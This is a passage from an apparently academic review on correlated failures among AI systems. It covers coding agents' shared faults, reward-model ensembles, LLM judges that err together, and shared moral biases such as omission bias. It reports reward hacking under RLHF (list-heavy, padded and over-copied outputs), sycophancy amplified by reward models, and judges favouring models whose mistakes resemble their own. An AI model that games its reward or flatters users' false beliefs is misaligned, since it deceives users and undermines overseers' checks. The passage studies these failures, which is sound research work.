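Comparing the outputs works better than voting, as it did with the students' programs. All three of the agents' programs in a trio are wrong together on an average of 20 inputs per million, so flagging every disagreement would miss 20 failures per million, while voting would miss 131. For trios of the students' programs, all three were wrong together on about 1 input per million. The agents' programs were individually more reliable, but trios of them would produce about eighteen times as many failures with no warning.

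### Misconception or ambiguous wording

Ron and colleagues' own analysis of the faults only weakly supports their conclusion that most of the shared errors come from weaknesses in the specification. The course version of the text asks whether three points can lie "within or on a circle" of the given radius, and no reasonable reader would take that to mean all three must lie on it.

Another fault does come from the wording. Two of the conditions concern the angle at a point, and the specification lets programmers measure it in either direction, so the same angle can be 170 degrees or 190. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but programmers must compare numbers with a supplied function that ignores small relative differences, and in very close cases the two measurements give different answers. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle one way and the reference program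 measured it the other. This probably explains the ten inputs on which two programs failed together. If so, the ambiguity accounts for ten of the 429 coincident failures and the misconception about circles for the other 419.

The two kinds of fault need different remedies. One more sentence in the specification would settle the question of angles, and until it is added neither program is clearly wrong. A reviewer who reread the condition about circles would find nothing to correct. Moral instructions can fail in both ways. If a hospital's rules require "the family's agreement", one learner may ask the patient's spouse and another every adult child, and the hospital can say which it meant. A learner that takes any signed form as consent, even from a patient who could not read it, has misunderstood a rule that may be clear.

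Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, offer some evidence on how to find ambiguities before they cause trouble. They had one instance of a model write three small services with tests, then asked other instances, which had not seen the first one's work, to write further tests. They had deliberately left five points open in one specification. The instances that wrote tests before seeing the program raised two of these points in at least three runs out of five. An instance that could see the program from the start never raised them.

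A fresh instance that wrote tests both before and after seeing the program also detected 95% of the faults planted in the services, compared with 85% for the first model's own tests. A model from another company that followed the same steps detected 85%. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so the other company's model may have been weaker at the task. The study shows the value of a checker that has not seen the first answer, but it gives no information about misconceptions that both models share, because the original programs were all correct.

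### Twelve models and 224 problems

Ron and colleagues used a single problem, the missile task, and ran each combination of agent, model and language only once. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues ran a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

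They measured independence for each pair of programs. If program i fails Fᵢ of T tests and program j fails Fⱼ, the number of shared failures expected by chance is FᵢFⱼ/T. The score Z is the observed number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation of chance overlaps:

Z = (O − FᵢFⱼ/T) / √(FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1)))

Two programs that each fail four of ten tests would share 1.6 failures on average if their failures were independent. If they share all four, Z is 3. A Z of zero is consistent with independence, and a negative Z means the programs tend to fail on different tests.

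The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and about 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average rose to 3.39. Part of that rise may be an artefact, since Z grows with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge cases. The formula also assumes that all tests are equally hard, so the kind of differences in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described would raise Z too.

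Nogueira and colleagues therefore also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand to find the causes. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of using a grid's overall dimensions and ignoring how its values were arranged. Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity. An operator who saw such programs disagree could wrongly conclude that the agents that wrote them had approached the problem differently.

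They also measured how much voting gained, as a fraction of what it would have gained if failures were independent:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

Here a program or panel counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Five programs voting together raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, an effectiveness of 0.44. Panels drawn from a single model had an effectiveness of only 0.24. Mixing languages helped a little. Asking for unconventional solutions made hardly any difference, so developers can't get much forced diversity by rewording the prompt.

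The best mixed pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that its stronger member, GPT-OSS, scored alone. Littlewood and colleagues described this danger of pairing a good method with a worse one. The figures may not hold for newer systems, because the study left out the largest models of its time and failures were less correlated among its stronger models than among its weaker ones. However, contest problems have precise wording and one correct behaviour, which should make them a favourable case for independence.

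### Finding a shared fault without a reference program

In the missile experiment, Ron and colleagues could identify the eighteen programs as wrong because they had written a reference program and checked it with 82 tests. An operator who had only two of the 48 programs, chosen at random, would have had a 14% chance of picking two of the eighteen. Such a pair should agree on all 419 inputs, since both make the same mistake. An operator with all 48 would have seen them split 30 to 18. That is a clear warning, but it doesn't show which side is right. The majority happened to be correct. Anyone can check the geometry by drawing the three points, but if moral learners split in a similar way, people might still disagree about the right answer.

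Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how well disagreement alone detects errors. They had each of 16 models write several programs per task. When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so the chance of a disagreement is at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong. Disagreement detected about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, with no false alarms. In the remaining third, all the programs gave the same wrong outputs. Writing fifty programs per task instead of ten raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points.

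For moral learners, there are no false alarms only if every question has one right answer, but the missed third is a problem under any standard.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that developers should measure independence for each pair of systems instead of assuming that systems from different companies are independent, since those companies may license the same model or train on the same public text. The missile programs support this argument. Any two of the sixteen that fail only on the 419 inputs fail together about 2,400 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, while none of the sixteen ever fails on the same input as the program with 435 failures of its own. An organisation could test pairs of moral learners in this way on cases whose answers nobody disputes, but a small test could miss shared failures. The sixteen missile programs were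 right on 99.96% of inputs, so a trial of a few hundred inputs would probably have found none.

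## Groups of reward models trained on the same human preferences

Human values have no equivalent of the missile experiments' reference program, yet AI developers routinely train reward models to learn them. A reward model learns from human preferences to score an AI's outputs, and developers use its scores as a stand-in for what people value. Because a single reward model makes mistakes, researchers have tried training several and combining or comparing their scores.

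### From human choices to a score

A rater reads a prompt x and two answers, and chooses one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. The reward model r gives each answer a number. Training adjusts the model over thousands of such choices to reduce the loss

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

E is the average over all the choices, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts a difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives that choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the rater had made the opposite choice, the loss would be 1.31. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the raters' choices, regardless of their reasons.

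Developers then use the scores to steer a language model. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the language model itself to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model they started from. The KL term measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets the penalty for moving.

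Both methods search for answers with high scores, which include very good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. Reward hacking occurs when the search raises the score by finding overrated answers. The risk grows as the search continues, because the outputs become less like the ones the raters judged.

### Why several scores should be safer

Reward models trained separately should agree on familiar answers, where the raters' choices constrain them, and differ on strange ones. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model should therefore score badly with the others. Researchers combine the scores of J models in several ways:

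- the mean, (r₁ + … + r_J) / J
- the minimum, min(r₁, …, r_J)
- the mean less a penalty for disagreement, mean − k · s, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and k sets the size of the penalty

Suppose three reward models score three answers, and a careful reader would rank the clear answer first.

| | Clear | Off-topic | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Model 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
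| Model 3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 1.10 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Mean − s | 1.02 | −0.33 | 1.92 |

Model 1 alone would select the off-topic answer. The mean still ranks that answer above the clear one, while the minimum and the penalised mean rank it last. But all three rules select the padded answer, because every model overrates it by about the same amount.

### Changing the random seed

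*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google, 2023) tested how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. The researchers pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of web text. The five copies at each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the sample of text it sees. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, again with different seeds, to make 25 reward models for each size and task.

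The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. The first two used human preferences, and the third used labels for whether one text followed from another.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest ones predicted 71.4% of raters' choices between Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when picking the best of 64 summaries. Two models with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining seeds.

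The published scores also show how well one model can check another. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 points higher than an unselected one. The difference was 89% as large when scored by models that shared its pretraining seed, and 76% as large when scored by models with a different pretraining seed. The models that shared its seed overrated many of the same summaries it did.

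Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and used them to select answers. A larger reward model then judged how often the selected answer beat one from the starting model. With the largest members and the mean as the scoring rule, the win rates were:

| | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
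| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The rule for combining scores mattered less than which models were in the group. The plain mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. More cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller models on Reddit summaries.

RLHF optimizes the reward more strongly than best-of-n selection does, and it produced overt reward hacking. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's score from −0.40 to −1.78 for single reward models, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. Diversity in pretraining thus prevented about two-thirds of the drop in this case.

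Even these figures may be too favourable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the models it evaluated. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles, but it revealed more reward hacking after RLHF, evidently because the larger reward model shared some of the errors it was meant to detect.

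Pretraining a model five times takes a lot of compute, and the members of some later ensembles differ much less from one another. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring heads attached to one frozen language model, each with only about 2,000 trainable parameters, and uses the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. If Eisenstein and colleagues' results apply here, that spread will understate the real uncertainty, because the heads share all their pretraining.

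### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which RLHF pushed outputs far from anything the raters had seen, even with the most diverse ensembles.

In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the assistant was trained with the ensemble as its reward model, about half of its answers were lists. The share was also about half with three of the ensemble's five members when each was used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

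These hacks probably have different causes. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and RLHF magnified both tendencies. They showed no such preference for lists, so that error must come from something else the members shared, such as their architecture or the way they generalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

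With the news summaries, by contrast, the reward models may have been right by the standard they had learned, because a short summary without figures contains little that could contradict the article. The error was using factual consistency as the only standard, and no number of accurate models would have exposed it.

### What the data leave open and what they teach

An earlier experiment shows how well ensembles can work when the preferences are sound. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a simulated grid with two rooms joined by a doorway, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. They generated artificial preferences from the true reward and trained reward networks on them. The agent that supplied the training examples rarely left the inner room, so the data contained little information about the outer one. Single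 networks sometimes assigned high rewards there by accident.

McKinney and colleagues then froze each learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Some agents trained on a single network's reward earned almost nothing, far less than the original agent, but every agent trained on the mean of five networks did at least as well as the original. Averaging had made the accidental rewards too small to attract the agent.

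The artificial preferences contained random noise but no systematic bias, so the networks' errors came mainly from gaps in the data. Each network filled these gaps differently, and the differences largely cancelled out. Human preferences also contain systematic biases, which training with a different random seed does not remove.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this distinction into a formula. Write each member's error as c + uⱼ, where c is the part that all members share and uⱼ is the part peculiar to member j. If these parts are independent of one another, then

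Var(error of the mean) = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the mean squared distance of the members' scores from their average. Suppose Var(c) and Var(u) are both 0.5. A single model has an error variance of 1, five have 0.6 and fifty have 0.51. If the shared variance doubled to 1, the error variance of the five would rise from 0.6 to 1.1, while their disagreement would remain 0.4.

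Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a matching result for the language model trained on the scores. As the ensemble grows, the language model approaches the one that would result from training on the members' long-run average score. The reward hacking caused by individual errors disappears if that average is right, but the language model learns any bias the average has.

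Afrin and Shihab also proved that which of these situations holds cannot be determined from the members' scores. Suppose every model scores lists one point higher than equivalent prose. Lists may really be one point better, or all the models may overrate them by one point. The scores and the disagreement among the models are identical in both cases, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish them.

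Good outside evidence is also hard to find. If developers use one outside judge, they can't tell its mistakes from an error shared by all the members. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges whose errors are independent. When they compared two judges from different model families, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. This is a poor sign for moral questions, most of which are open-ended.

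### How raters' habits reach every member

The loss formula shows why a bias in the preferences survives a change of seed. Suppose that raters choose answers with some feature over otherwise equal answers with probability p. The loss is lowest when σ(difference in scores) = p, so the feature adds

ln(p / (1 − p))

to an answer's score. This amount depends on the raters' choices and not on the seed.

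*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced several such features in a widely used preference dataset. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, jargon would add about 0.18 points to a reward model's score. This small bonus decides every otherwise equal comparison when an AI searches for the highest score, so a slight preference among raters can become a nearly constant habit in the AI.

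Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models of different sizes, from two model families, all trained on that collection. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked people which version was better. On jargon and on vagueness, the models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time on average. The models matched the majority much more often on lists, which the human judges also tended to favor.

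Adding training examples that marked the exaggerated answers as worse lowered the average rate of contradiction across all the features from 39.4% to 32.5%. Changing the data therefore removed part of an error the models shared. But three commercial language models also showed strong biases when they acted as judges, so this collection of data is unlikely to be the only cause.

A bias towards agreement matters more for learning values. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, wrote prompts in which a user expresses a false belief, and had reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues found similar rates in reward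 models with different architectures. The models may have failed on different prompts, however, so this is weaker evidence of common-mode failure than a count of shared failures would be.

### Different base models and different raters

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preferences but started from different companies' language models. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. An ensemble that mixed the two could therefore reveal a difference in values that changing only the random seed might not.

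The gap narrowed with more training, but closing most of it took about 100,000 preferences. Switching to a separate set of preferences made little difference. Christian and colleagues measured only this contrast in detail, so other biases may well depend more on who supplied the preferences. Their result is also a problem for ensembles, because members that share more data agree more, whether or not the data are right.

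Mixing model families did not prevent reward hacking in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). Four language models from different families judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and their average verdict served as the reward for training a language model. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average verdict kept improving. The judges had not been trained as reward models on a common set of preferences, so removing that shared cause was not enough to prevent the failure. However, one of the four judges was the model being trained, which made the panel less independent than it could have been.

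Afrin and Shihab's own tests are consistent with this. In one, four reward models carried about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. In another, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution. Single judges picked a correct solution for about 7% of the problems on average, and using the mean score of five judges raised this to 10%. None of the more elaborate scoring rules was clearly better than the mean.

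Another approach preserves the raters' disagreements instead of averaging them away. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports ensembles in which the split among the reward models should match the split among people, so if 70% of raters prefer an answer, about 70% of the models should too. Ensembles of two to four reward models matched the raters' votes better than an ideal single model that always sided with the majority. In the care-home case, such an ensemble could preserve the residents' objection to locked doors as a minority view, if the developers had collected it.

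Recruiting new raters may not remove a bias that is common among people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes biases such as sycophancy to human habits that rater instructions seldom cover. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, though they have not yet tested this.

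The studies of 2025 and 2026 support Eisenstein and colleagues' finding and add human habits and the base model to the list of shared causes. A more direct test of separate preference data would be to train each reward model on the choices of a different group, such as nurses, relatives and residents, and check which errors all the models still make.

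## Language models that make the same mistakes, including moral ones

Reward models that learn from the same set of preferences have an obvious common cause of error. General-purpose language models can also make the same mistakes, although they come from competing companies with different data and training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time.

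Kim and colleagues found that models with the same provider or architecture tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they had different providers and architectures. An organisation that picks the best model from each company may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for chance agreement:

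κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were independent, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes each model's confidence into account.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Goel and colleagues also report that leading models' mistakes became more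 similar as the models became more capable.

### The effective number of votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel loses when its members err together. Suppose that k judges assess the same items and that the errors of any two have a correlation of φ. The correlation is zero if one judge's error gives no information about another's, and one if they always err together. If a single judge's error has variance σ², the variance of the panel's average error is

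σ² · (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges would be equivalent to nearly two. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

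If the judges had voted independently, the majority should have been right on about 94% of items. It was right on 72%, almost exactly the score of the best single judge. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Kohli's forecast allowed for some items dividing the human annotators more than others, but this explained only 7% of the shortfall. Some items were evidently hard for the models but not for people.

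All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, so on 29 items all nine gave the same wrong label. On the other 22 of the 51, they split between the two wrong labels, so comparing their answers would have shown that some were wrong.

Comparing the judges' answers thus missed 29 errors, while a majority vote made 280. But it would also have sent 681 items to a reviewer, more than two-thirds of the total. A panel of nine does somewhat better at this task than its 2.18 effective votes imply, since between two and three independent judges with the same average error rate would all be wrong about as often as the whole panel. The formula describes how precise a panel's average is, which is not quite the same as how often at least one member is right.

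Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation, which averaged 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly reduced the effective number of votes, to 1.94.

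An "error" in this study is any departure from the human majority, which may not be a mistake if the sentence is ambiguous. Ambiguity isn't the main explanation for the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. A more serious limitation for moral questions is that most annotators can be wrong, and nine models that all shared their view would then count as correct.

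Kohli estimates that a panel of human annotators is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the models. The human estimate is probably too high, because Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the pooled answers rather than following individual annotators from item to item. This method removes any correlation caused by people with similar backgrounds making similar mistakes.

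Research from 2026 is mixed on whether better models make more similar mistakes. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, which implies that the average correlation rose from 0.39 to about 0.44. But this comparison removed only two judges, and Nogueira and colleagues found that among models that write code, the stronger ones had less correlated failures.

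### Looking for errors that a whole panel shares

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, is more optimistic about panels. Four models from different companies each solved a problem without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer won. On competition mathematics this beat taking repeated answers from one model, because wrong answers to such problems scatter while right ones coincide. The method fails when all the models give the same wrong answer, and Liu calls the rate at which this happens the shared-error floor. In the notation of Eckhardt and Lee's model,

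floor = E[θᴹ] × sᴹ

where M is the number of models, θ is the chance that a model errs on a given question, and s is the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer.

Suppose that four models are each wrong on 20% of questions and that their errors have a correlation of 0.47, the average Liu measured between companies. Under Liu's assumptions about how difficulty varies, all four err on 6.4% of questions. If half of all wrong answers are the tempting one, s is 0.5 and the floor is 0.4%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the floor is 6.4%, compared with 0.16% if errors were independent. Moral learners that give only a verdict of "permissible" or "impermissible" have this higher floor, and asking them to choose among several courses of action would lower it.

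In Liu's tests, all four models gave the same wrong answer on 14% of general-knowledge questions with ten options, 3% of graduate science questions and none of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. When all four agreed on an answer to a general-knowledge question, they were wrong 30% of the time. Liu argues that models rarely share misconceptions in mathematics but sometimes do in science. However, the rate on a set of olympiad problems was 4%, slightly higher than the rate for the science questions. Some of the shared science errors occurred because every model followed the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use.

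A unanimous answer alone is not enough to tell whether it belongs to the floor. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) looked for evidence that does not require an oracle. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a checker can establish this without knowing any arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

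Suppose two models assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, and the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim. Its answers are consistent, so a check for contradictions can't distinguish them from correct answers.

Gorbett and colleagues proved that no analysis of the models' verdicts alone can do better without further assumptions. If both models accept claim A and reject claim B in a pair, they are both right if A is true and both wrong if B is true, but their verdicts are the same in either case. This result parallels Afrin and Shihab's result about reward models, but applies to true-or-false claims.

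Across 15 models and four sets of claims, the check found between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. It found far fewer when they replaced the models' answers with verdicts from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Training the probes on both claims of each pair had made contradictions rarer but left many consistent errors.

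A moral learner that seeks reflective equilibrium revises its judgments until they no longer conflict, which may similarly remove the contradictions that would have exposed a shared error. An organisation that runs several such learners should therefore keep their unrevised judgments and compare those too.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to identify shared errors from the models' internal activity. Among the tenth of jointly accepted claims that it ranked as most suspect, between 31% and 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. But the detector was trained on claims with known answers, and it performed much worse on unfamiliar kinds of claim. Probes trained only to recognise true statements did better than the detector. Finding the shared errors therefore required a more accurate checker, which could not be built without an oracle.

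The same study explains why mixing model families helps less than one might hope. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If both error rates are 20%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured the same fall in correlation when they paired probes across families, and the rate of shared errors fell by less than one percentage point. With another type of probe, the rate of shared errors did not fall.

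### Omission bias and the tendency to answer "no"

Checks for contradiction also work on moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) used them to look for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better result. Psychologists have long observed this bias in people, such as parents who fear a vaccine's side effects more than the disease.

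Their first study compared four models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The models and the people responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than the people in the group problems. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended inaction, and did so more often than the people.

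A second study, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas without changing the choice. A model with omission bias would answer "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" and "yes" to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" Unlike people, most models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what that answer meant, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, names GPT-4o as the one exception. In a third study, with 491 participants, both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit.

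In the fourth study, the researchers looked for the cause of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the original pretrained model, the version its developer had fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, only the chatbot version had strong biases. This suggests that the cause is chatbot training, rather than human text in general or fine-tuning as such. Cheung and colleagues call this "some evidence", which is fair because the comparison covers a single model family.

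If they are right, the raters who guide chatbot training may never have noticed the problem. One rater may find advice to stay silent prudent, and another may find advice to speak up prudent when it answers a differently worded question. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two answers. Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate a model's answers is not enough to find biases of this kind.

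*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a larger scale, using 218 dilemmas. Each dilemma has two versions that offer the same two outcomes but reverse what happens by default. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is injured and in pain. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will put it down unless the driver objects. A person who thinks the deer should die quickly would answer "yes" to asking and "no" to objecting. Someone who answers "no" both times is accepting the default in each version, even though the outcomes are opposite.

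| Share of dilemmas | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

All 13 models chose inaction both times in some dilemmas. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones in all three families where Lee and colleagues could compare them. With Llama 3.1, for example, the rate fell from 49% for the smaller model to 11% for the larger one. At least for this bias, more capable models seem to share fewer errors.

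A model that simply prefers the word "no" would appear to have omission bias in this test, because "no" means inaction in both versions of every dilemma. GPT-4o, which had the lowest rate, was also the model that Cheung and colleagues had found free of the tendency to answer "no", so this tendency may explain some of the differences in the table. Lee and colleagues did not examine how training affects either bias.

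The way the researchers chose dilemmas provides a small test of detection by comparison. They had GPT-4.1-mini answer 657 dilemmas from five philosophical positions, including utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on total well-being, and Kantian ethics, which judges them by rules that everyone could follow. They kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least two positions consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The first eight models they tested chose inaction both times in 30% of these dilemmas, but in only about 12% of a sample of the rest. Disagreement among the five positions therefore identified dilemmas on which other models were more likely to contradict themselves, even though a single model had answered for all five positions.

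By contrast, asking a model to check its own first answer backfired. When Lee and colleagues told the eight models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, the average rate of double inaction rose from 30% to 40%. Asking them to imagine the reversed version of the dilemma raised it to 57%. Reasoning step by step before giving any answer reduced it to 14%, but raised the rate of double action from 6% to 14%.

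### Biases in common and biases that oppose each other

Some moral biases seem to run in the same direction in every model family. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) tested whether nine models from six families judged sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" to be fair. The study used 550 sentences, each rewritten in 26 ways that changed only the subject. The models judged sentences fair more often when the subject was non-binary and less often when it was a man or "you". Grok 4, the most accurate of the nine, was 19.6% more likely to judge a sentence fair when its subject was one non-binary person.

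If an organisation showed all nine models the same sentence about a man, they might well agree, and their agreement would hide the bias. Showing one model several versions of the sentence reveals the bias. Comparing one model's answers to varied questions can therefore expose an error that comparing several models' answers to the same question does not.

Other studies find that models differ. Xu, Zhu and Yan's *Bias in Decision-Making for AI’s Ethical Dilemmas* reports 50,400 trials in which nine models had to choose between people described by attributes such as race or age. Every model was biased, but the groups they preferred depended on the model and the dilemma. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action, while the other ten models leaned towards inaction.

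Opposing biases help detect errors, as Bishop's example of two oppositely faulty reactor programs showed. If Gemma chooses inaction in both versions of a dilemma and Gemini chooses action in both, they disagree each time, and a reviewer learns that something is wrong. If Gemma were instead paired with GPT-4o-mini, which has much the same bias, the two would often agree on both versions. An organisation could use tests like these to choose a panel of models biased in different directions, instead of choosing models by company.

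Some apparent moral biases in language models may come from how the options are presented. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' choices. They conclude that some earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold up. Two models that both favour option A may appear to share a value when they share only a bias towards that label. Researchers can guard against this by swapping the order and labels of the options. If they omit this step, they can mistake one common-mode failure, a shared label bias, for another, a shared moral error.

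### The same verdict on different grounds

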